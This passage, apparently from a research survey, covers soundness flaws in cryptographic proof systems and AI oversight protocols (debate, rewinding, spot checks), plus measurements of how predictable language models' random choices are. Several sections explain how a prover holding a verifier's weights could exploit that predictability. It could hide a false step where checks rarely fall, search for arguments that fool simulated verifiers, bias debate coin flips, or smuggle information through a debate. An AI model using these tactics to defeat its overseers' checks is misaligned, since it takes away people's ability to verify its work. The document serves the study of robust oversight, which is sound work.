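OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. Proof systems consist of layers, and the developers of each layer may assume that another one hashes a particular value. Hashing takes time, which puts pressure on developers to leave values out. Ordinary tests run an honest prover, which passes whether or not the hash is complete, and randomly altering proofs almost never produces a forgery.

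Some libraries reduce the risk by automatically hashing every message the prover sends. But public inputs often reach the verifier separately, and a programmer can still forget to hash them. This happened in Binius64, even though its developers had built it around a transcript with automatic hashing.

Other reports from 2026 describe similar flaws. In January, CVE Reports' *GHSA-RJR4-V43M-PXQ6* (2026) described two values that Triton VM left out of its hash. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-46654* (2026) recorded that a prover could give Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, different transcripts that produced identical challenges. Versions 0.4.3 and 0.5.3 fix this. A researcher who publishes as this-vishalsingh found that another program filled unused space with zeros before hashing, so a list of three numbers had the same hash as that list with a zero added. Its developers have also fixed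 the flaw.

### Has anyone used these flaws?

Bernhard and colleagues, the Solana Foundation, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws they described. This is more reassuring when a forgery would be noticeable. With the June 2025 Solana flaw, the recipient and the fee-collecting authority could have decrypted the amounts and seen that something was wrong, but a forged Helios ballot would have looked like any other.

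Attackers have exploited mistakes in closely related software. In September 2026, people who called themselves white-hat hackers took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $320 million, from the Liquid network. They returned 3,400 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Liquid Hackers Return 3,400 Bitcoin Taken via Elements Bug* (2026). Bitquery reports that one of the fixes changed how Liquid's software labels range proofs it has already checked, so that the values in a label can no longer run together. The earlier flaw resembles the ambiguous encoding in the threshold-signature libraries, but it affected the software's record of past checks, not its challenges.

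## Theory of oversight protocols: can a more capable AI anticipate its verifier?

In the deployed systems described above, a program computed each challenge. When a language model acts as the verifier, the model writes the challenge itself. Its next message is

$$q=V(\theta,h,r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h$ for the conversation so far (including the model's instructions), and $r$ for the coins.

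### What the weights give away

A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program uses random bits to draw one. A prover that has the weights and the conversation can compute the same probabilities. Multiplying them gives the exact probability of any question $q$ with tokens $q_1,\dots,q_k$:

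$$\Pr[q\mid h]=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}[q_i\mid h,q_1,\dots,q_{i-1}].$$

The prover can also run its copy of the model thousands of times to see which questions come up. It still doesn't learn which one the verifier will ask next, because that depends on $r$, which isn't in the weights.

A soundness bound already covers a prover that has $\theta$ built in or has the source code. The bound requires that only the verifier has access to the randomness, as *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes.

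The designer has to calculate the soundness error from the questions the verifier actually asks. Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of them false, and the verifier asks about one step at a time. If it chose steps uniformly at random, a dishonest prover would survive 20 questions with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. But suppose it asks about step 7 only 1% of the time and about each of the others 11% of the time. A prover with the verifier's weights can put the false step in position 7 and survive with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. The verifier's soundness error is 82% whether or not the prover has the weights, and a more intelligent prover can't do any better.

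### How a prover can recover the draw

Some ways of running a model remove $r$ from the formula or reveal it. The simplest is decoding without sampling, where the model always writes its most probable token. A prover with the weights can then compute the next question exactly, and can use its own copy to see where different answers lead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* defines a deterministic verifier as one that always selects the same challenge for a given history and record, where the record is the verifier's private notes. If the record contains something random that the prover hasn't seen, even a deterministic verifier can be unpredictable.

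Sampling doesn't help if the prover can learn the seed. Developers often fix the seed so that they can reproduce a result, and a log that records the seed also reveals it if the prover can read the log before the conversation ends.

A prover may also have access to a running copy of the verifier with its coins already fixed. It can send the copy a trial answer, read the next question, and then choose a better answer for the real conversation. This is equivalent to restarting the verifier with the same coins.

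Finally, a verifier model may sample its questions and still ask nearly the same one every time. If one question has probability 0.9, the prover can prepare for it and predict correctly nine times out of ten without knowing the verifier's random bits. Telling the model to choose at random only helps if its choices are close to uniform. It is safer to have a separate program draw a random number after the prover has committed, and have the model ask about the passage with that number.

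### Passing without predicting

These precautions preserve a bound on soundness error, but nobody has proved such a bound for a learned verifier. Sum-check has one because a false polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few points. There is no comparable theorem that a false argument must fail most of the questions a language model or a person would ask. The worst-case error is still well defined, but it could be close to 1.

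A capable prover with the verifier's weights can search for that worst case. It could write 100,000 arguments for a false claim, run each one against several hundred simulated verifiers with different coins, and submit the one that passes most often. Fresh coins don't protect against this, because the prover has a convincing answer to nearly every question the verifier might ask and so never has to predict a challenge. A more capable prover can also search more effectively, even though it is no better at guessing a fair coin.

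Repetition may not help either. If the best false argument passes a review 99% of the time, it passes all 20 of 20 independent reviews about 82% of the time. Requiring it to pass 300 reviews lowers that to 5%, but an honest argument that also passes each review 99% of the time would be accepted just as rarely. Repetition helps only if honest arguments pass each review clearly more often than the best false ones.

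That isn't a safe assumption for current AI verifiers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model may miss a flawed argument, or reject a good one, when the subject is near the limit of its competence. In an experiment from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Haiku 4.5 reviewed another model's answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. It accepted 32.1% of the false answers and 25.0% of the true ones without any change. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed a different prover's answers and accepted 36.9% of the false ones and 73.5% of the true ones. Neither prover was trying to deceive its verifier, so these figures are weak evidence about the worst case.

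Model judges also tend to prefer answers because of their position, their length, or because the judge wrote them, and a prover could exploit this. With human reviewers, a prover can present an accurate answer in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake when checking it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires a soundness bound that holds for every prover strategy and doesn't accept an average success rate as evidence of soundness. It says that free-form dialogue doesn't provide such a bound.

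This objection is more serious than the worry about prediction, because it applies even to a verifier with perfect randomness. Unpredictable questions provide a guarantee only if, for any false claim, a known proportion of them would expose it.

### Random checks inside a conversation

Some tasks do provide such a proportion. In the main example of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists all $J$ requirements for the schedule, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then draws one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, each draw finds it with probability at least $1/J$, however well the AI can simulate the organiser.

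Questions that follow the conversation have no such guarantee. The organiser can still ask them, provided that each round uses a random requirement with a fixed probability $\lambda$. If the organiser carries out any check correctly with probability at least $c$, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-\frac{c\lambda}{J}.$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar q$. The organiser accepts when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$ and rejects as soon as a check fails. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

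The organiser needs many checks when a schedule might contain only one conflict. With 100 requirements, $c=0.9$ and $\delta=5\%$, the organiser needs 332 passed checks if every question is random, and 665 if half of them follow the conversation.

Checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) takes much less computation than recomputing it. To test the claim $AB=C$, the reviewer picks a random list $v$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. This test, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, rejects a wrong product at least half the time. In an illustrative calculation that allows for human error, five passed tests reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3%. The randomness matters a great deal because a prover that knew $v$ beforehand could put all its errors in a column of $C$ where $v$ has a zero, and the test would miss them.

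### Why human judgement must remain a black box

Many tasks that people want to oversee depend on human judgement at every step. For example, a contract is good only if lawyers would approve its clauses. Theorists model this judgement as a black-box oracle, which a protocol can query but not inspect. A result relativises if it still holds when all parties have access to an arbitrary oracle.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute as saying the same. The reasoning is that we can ask a person a question, but we have no circuit that computes the person's answer.

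Sum-check depends on having such a circuit. Its verifier ends by evaluating a polynomial at random inputs such as $x_1=10$, which have no logical meaning. If part of the polynomial stands for human judgement, the verifier has to ask a person about a clause that doesn't exist. The real judgements determine the value at that point, but with 100 yes-or-no variables, computing it can take all $2^{100}$ of them. Without this last check, the prover can defend a false sum to the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that theorems such as IP = PSPACE are false once computations can use a black box.

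The restriction doesn't apply if the judgement comes from an AI model with known weights, because running the model is an ordinary computation. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, cite existing systems that prove what a large language model computed. Such a proof shows that the model gave a certain judgement, but not that the judgement is right.

### When one wrong answer decides everything

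Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. Chiesa and colleagues describe the computation behind the proof. It uses a table with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns, filled with random bits held only by the oracle. The prover claims that one row contains only zeros. Given that row, the computation confirms the claim by reading the row's $m$ bits.

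Suppose $m$ is 1,000 and the prover names a row with a single 1. A verifier that reads 50 random bits of that row misses the 1 with probability 95%. Even with perfect randomness, the verifier has to read nearly the whole row to catch a lie this small reliably, and that is as much work as the computation itself.

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, avoids the problem by considering only robust computations. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. A changed answer may alter later questions, so those questions are recomputed, and only deliberate changes count toward $\varepsilon$. To support a false output of a robust computation, the prover must give wrong answers to more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, so random checks can find one.

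This condition is demanding. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. If one passage is bad, changing one answer out of 10,000 reverses the verdict. So $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/10,000, and a verifier that makes $2/\varepsilon$ checks would make more than 20,000. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests asking several people and taking the majority answer. But with five readers for each passage, changing three answers out of 50,000 still reverses the verdict, and the verifier needs more than 33,000 checks. Robustness suits verdicts that depend on many passages at once, such as whether most of a long document is accurate.

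### Binding the prover before the spot check

The simplest of the three protocols for robust computations uses a hash tree, which combines a long list into one short value, the root, and later lets the prover reveal single entries. It runs as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and sends the root of a hash tree that contains every question to the oracle and its answer.
2. It proves with Kilian's protocol that this list leads to the claimed output.
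3. The verifier draws $2/\varepsilon$ random positions in the list, and the prover reveals those entries.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

For $\varepsilon=1\%$, the verifier makes 200 queries, whether the computation makes ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is below $0.99^{200}$, or 13.4%. The theorem guarantees a soundness error of at most 1/2, which repetition can reduce.

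As in any spot check, the prover must not know the 200 positions before it sends the root. If a good random source supplies the positions, the prover can learn nothing about them from the verifier's program and weights, but it may learn a lot if a language model picks them.

A hash tree binds only provers that can't find two inputs with the same hash. To get statistical soundness, the protocol uses checksums when later questions depend on earlier answers. The prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions, where a question may depend only on answers from lower levels. Among all lists that are close to the right one, no two have the same checksum, so the prover can't decide later which of them to defend. If no question depends on an earlier answer, checksums aren't necessary, because the prover can show that each question follows from the input. The number of oracle queries varies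 as follows, with $\sigma$ for the number of bits of security and $d$ for the number of levels:

| Computation | Soundness | Oracle queries by the verifier | What binds the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed by the input | Statistical, error $2^{-\sigma}$ | On the order of $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | The input |
| Robust, with $d$ levels of questions | Statistical, error $2^{-\sigma}$ | About $\sigma d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors | Checksums |
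| Robust, with any number of levels | Computational, error 1/2 | $2/\varepsilon$ | A hash tree |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Computational, negligible error | 1 | Polynomial commitments |

Sum-check needs an oracle with a meaningful value at a random point. As the last row shows, an oracle that is itself a polynomial, such as a suitably encoded database, has one, and a single query at that point is enough.

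### Rewinding the prover

An AI developer runs the prover on its own machines, so it can save and restore the prover's state, which classical verifiers can't do. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier save the state once the prover has worked out, but not sent, a long message. The verifier asks for one entry of the message, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The restored prover has no memory of the previous question, so its answer can't depend on that question, and the saved state serves as a commitment to the message.

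Rewinding reduces the number of oracle queries to the order of $1/\varepsilon$, with a soundness error of at most 1/3 even against provers with unlimited computing power. The computation needs to be robust only for the input in question. But the guarantee fails if the prover can write to storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. Rewinding also doesn't hide questions that the prover knew before the verifier saved its state, so the verifier must still draw its questions after saving.

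Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that call an image classifier up to 67 million times. At a soundness error of $2^{-40}$, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls. If the draws are independent, that many checks can achieve this error only if about 31% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false output. These computations must therefore have been extremely robust. After a one-time preparation, the verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the largest computation directly.

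The protocol uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI is subjecting hardness assumptions to closer scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard logic problems are to solve. If those results hold, they also imply a much faster attack on elliptic curves.

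Chiesa and colleagues instead rely on cryptography. If the oracle signs each answer, the prover can't invent one, and the verifier can check the signature without asking the oracle again. This works even for computations that aren't robust, but the verifier has to trust whoever holds the signing key, and soundness holds only against computationally bounded provers.

### Letting an opponent choose the question

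Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI provers defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. In complexity theory, DEBATE is the class of problems that such a judge can decide if the prover with the right answer plays well, and DEBATE = PSPACE. The proof is much simpler than that of IP = PSPACE. Every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $y_1$ there is an $x_2$...". One prover chooses the $x$'s, the other chooses the $y$'s, and the judge checks the formula at the chosen values. These values are ordinary zeros and ones, so the result holds with any oracle.

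The judge in a debate needs no randomness, because the opposing debater decides where the judge looks. With a single prover, a verifier without randomness can only check NP statements. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, debater A claims a result for a long computation and states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the result is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error. Debater B picks a half, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, a computation of a million steps is reduced to one step, which the judge checks.

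A can predict B's choices perfectly, since B will always pick a half that contains an error, but this doesn't help A. A judge that picked the halves by tossing coins would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single error.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can decide any problem in a class slightly larger than PSPACE by reading only about $\log n$ bits, or around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. If the judge does use coins, a majority vote over a fixed list of coin sequences can replace the randomness.

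All this depends on B being honest and able to find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that the debaters may differ in ability, and that both may lack a reason to tell the truth. A dishonest debater can sometimes quickly write an argument whose flaw would take its opponent exponential time to find. A debater that has its opponent's weights could also test many false arguments on a copy of the opponent and submit one whose flaw the copy misses. In debate, a debater gains more from anticipating its opponent than from anticipating the judge.

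### Cross-examination and the debaters' coins

Cross-examination lets the debaters and the judge question several copies of a debater separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest doing this by running the same model several times, or by deleting the earlier messages from its context. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so debater A has to be consistent, much as if the verifier could rewind it. A writes out the whole computation, debater B points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that place. A constant number of human judgements is then enough for any polynomial-time computation. At deployment there is no human judge, and the system trusts A's answer unless B objects.

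The protocol needs randomness again when human judgement varies. Suppose 30% of people would answer yes to a question, so the next bit of the computation should be 1 with probability 0.3. Debater A reports this probability. A copy of each debater then names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the numbers and keep only the fractional part. The bit is 1 if the result is at most 0.3. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is.

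This fails if A can predict B's number. If B always says 0.7, a copy of A can say 0.4. The sum, 1.1, becomes 0.1, and the bit is 1 every time. B can object, but the judge only tests whether A reported the right probability, and A did. A could bias the whole computation this way without making a false statement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' computer-checked version of the theorem takes its random numbers from an external source instead.

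The theorem for variable judgement also assumes a form of robustness, meaning that changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most $\eta$ changes the probability of the final output by less than $K\eta$. The judge then needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgements, however long the computation is. With the constants in the written protocol, that is about 20 million judgements for $K=1$, though the computer-checked version has different constants.

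The judge has to tolerate small errors in the reported probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this tolerance to convey unrelated information while still winning the debate with a correct answer.

### Models trained to prove their answers

In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a fixed, hand-specified program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that it must be sound against every prover. The model's success rate at proving correct answers is measured only as an average over typical inputs. If training goes badly, the model fails to prove correct answers, but it gains no ability to prove incorrect ones.

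This removes the objection to learned verifiers but covers far fewer tasks. Guan and colleagues note that the approach works for computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most questions of human judgement. Where such a proof exists, the soundness bound holds even if the model has practised against the verifier's program millions of times and can reproduce it exactly, as long as the verifier tosses fresh coins for each answer.

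## Measurements: how predictable language models' random choices are

A verifier model that picks its own checks is hard to predict only if its choices are close to uniform. Several groups have measured how models choose when asked to pick at random without tools.

### An audit of 11 models

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. The simplest were a biased coin and a uniform number between 0 and 1. They collected 1,000 samples per distribution in two ways. In batch mode, the model wrote all 1,000 in a single response. In the other mode, each sample came from a separate request that didn't include the earlier ones. They tested whether the samples fit the target distribution, using a threshold that a perfect generator would pass about 99% of the time.

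In batch mode, the median model passed the test for one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best model passed 40%. With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models failed every test, and the other passed only the one for the biased coin. The flaws were large, although a test with 1,000 samples can also detect quite small ones. For the uniform distribution, the independent samples were typically off by about 0.15, on a measure where always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

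Batch mode works better because the model can see its earlier numbers and fill the gaps. A verifier that starts a new conversation for every check can't do this.

The bias also appears when the random choice is only part of a larger task. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer placed uniformly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%.

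### One check in ten

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models tested behaved roughly like a switch that flips at 50%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, made almost no difference.

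Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix*, found the same in newer models that reason before answering. Foster told Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose one letter with probability 10% and another with probability 90%. None of them chose the 10% letter in 120 attempts.

This could be serious for a verifier that mixes random checks with ordinary questions. In the protocol for checking a conference schedule, each round has to be a random check with a fixed probability $\lambda$. A model told to set $\lambda$ to 10% and left to decide when to check might never check, and the soundness bound would then guarantee nothing.

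The models chose differently when they could see their earlier choices. Foster had each model choose between two equally likely letters ten times in a row. Five of the six models switched letters in 80–99% of consecutive decisions. Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, while a fair coin would do so in about 12. Even when the totals are balanced, anyone who has seen a model's last choice can usually predict its next one.

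### From a distribution to a prover's odds

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues gave models a task much like a verifier's. They told the model that it was guarding four servers, A to D, and had to pick one to inspect, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit the choice. Over 1,024 independent requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose A 0.2% of the time, B 29.7%, C 70.0% and D 0.1%.

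The min-entropy of this choice depends only on its likeliest value:

$$-\log_2 0.700\approx0.51\text{ bits},$$

compared with 2 bits for a uniform choice among four. Suppose the servers are four parts of an argument, and the verifier picks one to check in each round, with the same probabilities every time. The prover's chances are then:

| | Uniform choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice |
|---|---|---|
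| Guessing which part the verifier will check | 25% | 70% |
| Guessing correctly 20 times in a row | About 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 1,250 |
| Hiding one false part from a single check | 75% | 99.9% |
| Hiding one false part from 20 checks | 0.3% | 98% |

The first two rows apply to protocols where the prover has to prepare for a particular challenge, as in the public-coin protocol for graph isomorphism. The last two apply to spot checks, where the prover only needs to know which part the verifier is least likely to check. The 1.49 missing bits can multiply a soundness error by up to 2.8, by the general bound for biased coins.

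The figure for D is imprecise because it rests on about one inspection in 1,024 requests. But even if the true inspection rate were 0.5%, a false part in that position would escape inspection in all 20 checks about 90% of the time. A prover can find the rarely inspected position without the verifier's weights, since anyone who can query the same model can repeat the experiment.

The prover may also be able to influence the verifier's choice. Gu and colleagues asked a model to pick uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire, and it picked "up" most often. When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it picked "left" and "right" most often. A prover that controls the order of its steps could put a false step in a position the verifier rarely checks.

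Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found similar biases across 200 questions with equivalent options, half of them with images. They told seven models to choose at random, without reasoning first, and repeated each question 50 times. In the worst cases, a model gave the same answer 97% of the time instead of the ideal 25%. The bias can also depend on the language. On the image questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.67 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, on an entropy scale where 1 is uniform.

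### Asking the model for a random string

A model could write a random-looking string and compute its choice from that, instead of choosing an item directly. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested whether such strings are random enough. They asked six models for 16-character strings drawn from the 95 printable characters, and collected 1,000 strings from each. None of the models used the characters uniformly. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 but still favoured some heavily.

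A 16-character string drawn from only 29 distinct characters can have at most 78 bits of min-entropy, instead of 105. That would be more than enough if the model chose each character independently, but models also repeat whole sequences. In another test, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began strings with the same eight characters, leaving only the other eight to guess.

Passwords generated by a language model can look random but be easy to guess. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a password in 50 separate conversations, gave the same one 18 times. Password calculators rated a typical example at about 100 bits, but Irregular used the frequency of characters at each position to estimate about 27 bits of Shannon entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. The min-entropy is only about 1.5 bits, because guessing the most common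 password succeeds 36% of the time. If a verifier used such a password as its secret seed, a prover could often guess it on the first try.

To reduce bias, Guo and colleagues propose that the model write two strings, shuffle each, and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order, and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same biased source, either is equally likely to be the later one, so most of the bias cancels out, though counting ties as 0 leaves a small bias. The 16 resulting bits form a number between 0 and 1.

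Of the three methods compared, this one came closest to the target distribution in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. This is good evidence that the method reduces bias, and weaker evidence that it makes the choices unpredictable. The argument holds only if the two strings are independent, but the model writes both in the same response. A model that always wrote the same two strings and shuffled them the same way would produce the same number every time.

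### Training makes the choice narrower

Much of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason, and give answers that people prefer. Gu and colleagues examined the probabilities that two versions of the model OLMo3-7B gave to each digit when asked for a uniformly random digit. The base model's most likely digit had a probability of 13.6%, close to the ideal 10%. The version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.4%.

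West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much this hurts performance in games. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four further-trained ("aligned") versions, in two sizes. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a simple program. Before each round, the program read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. The program was like a prover that has the verifier's weights but not its random coins.

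A uniformly random player would lose a third of the rounds. The larger base model lost 49.4%, and Meta's instruction-trained version of it lost 67.1%. The aligned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

West and Potts' game of hide-and-seek is closer to guessing which item a verifier will check. The model picks one of seven hiding places, and a program searches the place with the highest predicted probability. The program would find a uniformly random player 14% of the time. It found the larger base model 24.5% of the time and Meta's instruction-trained version 69% of the time.

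The program looked only one round ahead, so an opponent that planned further might do better. It also received the probabilities directly, so the games don't show whether an AI prover would discover such patterns on its own.

A base model would be a poor verifier because it is worse at following instructions and still loses more often than a random player. Larger models aren't reliably more random either. When West and Potts asked models to pick a number from 0 to 10, every 70-billion-parameter version was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Better training might help, and Zhao and colleagues note that their results don't rule out future models that sample correctly.

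### Matching pennies

In Foster's main experiment, the model has to work out for itself that it should be unpredictable. Two players choose at the same time, one between Top and Bottom and the other between Left and Right. The first player, Row, wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the second, Column, wants to avoid a match. With a base prize of \$10, the payoffs are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
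|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets \$10 × $k$, Column \$10 | Row gets \$10, Column \$20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets \$10, Column \$20 | Row gets \$20, Column \$10 |

Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8. Raising $k$ makes Top more tempting, but in equilibrium Row still plays Top exactly half the time. If Row played Top more often, Column could profit by always playing Right. In equilibrium, Column plays Left with probability $1/k$.

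Foster tested six models, three of them open-weight, and never told them to randomise. At $k=8$, when the models reasoned first, all six played Top in at least 95% of their replies as Row. In an earlier experiment with this game, 96% of the human participants chose Top.

The models often worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then justified a single action anyway. Foster read 48 such replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

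To measure how much an opponent could gain from a model's predictability, Foster used half of the model's replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, then calculated what that action would earn against the other half. The opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. For the three commercial models, the opponent had only five earlier replies to each prompt to learn from. The calculation used a fixed response, so it doesn't show what an AI opponent that adapts during play would achieve.

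An opponent with its own copy of the model might not need any statistics. At $k=4$, two separate replies from Haiku, playing as Row, to the same prompt agreed 97% of the time, when 50% would be ideal. An opponent could run its copy once and expect the real model to make the same choice.

### Giving the model a random number

A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) called the problem fixable and suggested that models will learn to take their randomness from the operating system. Foster's experiment partly supports this. In a second version, the models could choose whether and how to use a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

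When the prompt stated the probabilities, the three commercial models used the tool every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3, about what perfect sampling would produce with so few attempts. When told to choose a letter with probability 10%, they now chose it between 7.5% and 11.7% of the time.

In the game, the results depended on whether the models used the tool. Haiku used it in 99% of its decisions, and its opponent no longer had a measurable advantage. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at $k=2$ but in only 7% at $k=4$ and $k=8$, and its opponent could still gain 11%. Gemini used it every time at $k=2$ and 38% of the time at $k=8$.

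This is probably because at $k=2$ neither action looks better, so a model has no reason not to toss a coin. As the prize for Top grows, one action starts to look better. In the replies Foster read from the version without the tool, Gemini and Gemma 4 often argued as Row that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. A verifier could easily reason the same way, since one step of an argument usually looks more suspicious than the rest. If it checks that step instead of drawing one at random, a prover can make a correct step look suspicious and put the error elsewhere.

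Using the tool also doesn't help if the model picks the wrong probabilities. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used it in 94% of its decisions at the higher prizes, but as Column it played Left about 31% of the time at $k=8$, when the right probability was 12.5%. Where the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends prescribing them as well as supplying the tool.

A model that can run code may still get poor random numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write Python, the models called an ordinary random-number function, but the environment appeared to start from the same seed on every request, so the results were nearly always the same. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time helped those that followed the instruction, though a prover that knows the time to within a second then has at most about four million seeds to try. Coding agents sometimes don't use a generator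 at all. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one.

If an outside program makes the draw and the model can't skip it, none of these biases affects which item the verifier checks. The program can also convert the random number into a choice, although models can often do this reliably themselves. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters turned a random number in the prompt into a digit from 0 to 9 with no detectable bias.

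## Experiments: AI provers facing AI verifiers

When the prover and verifier are both neural networks, the verifier may accept a false claim because the prover predicted the challenge and prepared for it, or because the verifier accepted a bad answer to a challenge the prover didn't predict. Researchers could tell these causes apart by revealing the challenges to the prover beforehand in half of the runs and checking whether it gets more false claims accepted. The main studies didn't make this comparison, so one has to infer the cause from how each experiment worked.

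### Verifiers that learn what to ask

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier learn its own questions. The researchers fix only who may send messages to whom, and for how many rounds. Training has to supply the rest. They describe these protocols:

| Protocol | Provers | What the verifier does | Statements it can check in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | One | Reads a single message and decides | NP |
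| mac | Two, one helpful and one not | Reads one message without knowing who sent it | MA (like NP, but the checker may toss coins) |
| debate | Two, on opposite sides | Follows their argument and decides | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Asks questions over several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two that can't communicate | Questions them separately | NEXP (written proofs may be exponentially long) |

Nip and mnip also have zero-knowledge versions, which add one network trained to extract extra information from the prover and another trained to imitate the conversation without the prover.

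Let $e_{\text{true}}$ be the highest probability that the nip verifier decides wrongly on any true statement, and $e_{\text{false}}$ the same for false statements. The verifier minimizes $e_{\text{true}}+e_{\text{false}}$. The prover minimizes $e_{\text{true}}-e_{\text{false}}$, which rewards it when the verifier accepts, whether or not the statement is true. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover then plays its best response, the optimal strategies form a valid interactive proof, provided that one exists. The definition of soundness also fixes the verifier before the prover, so the soundness error of a verifier that reached this optimum would not increase even if the prover had the verifier's weights.

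Training only approximates the optimum. The networks learn from limited examples, mostly by reducing their average error, and the verifier faces only the provers that training produces. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method, in its current form, doesn't guarantee safety.

The single-message protocol, adp, has the longest experimental history. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced it in 2021. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train language models over several rounds, mainly to get solutions that people could follow. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The verifier in this protocol sends no challenge for the prover to predict, so if a wrong solution is accepted, it is because the check was faulty.

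### Comparing graphs

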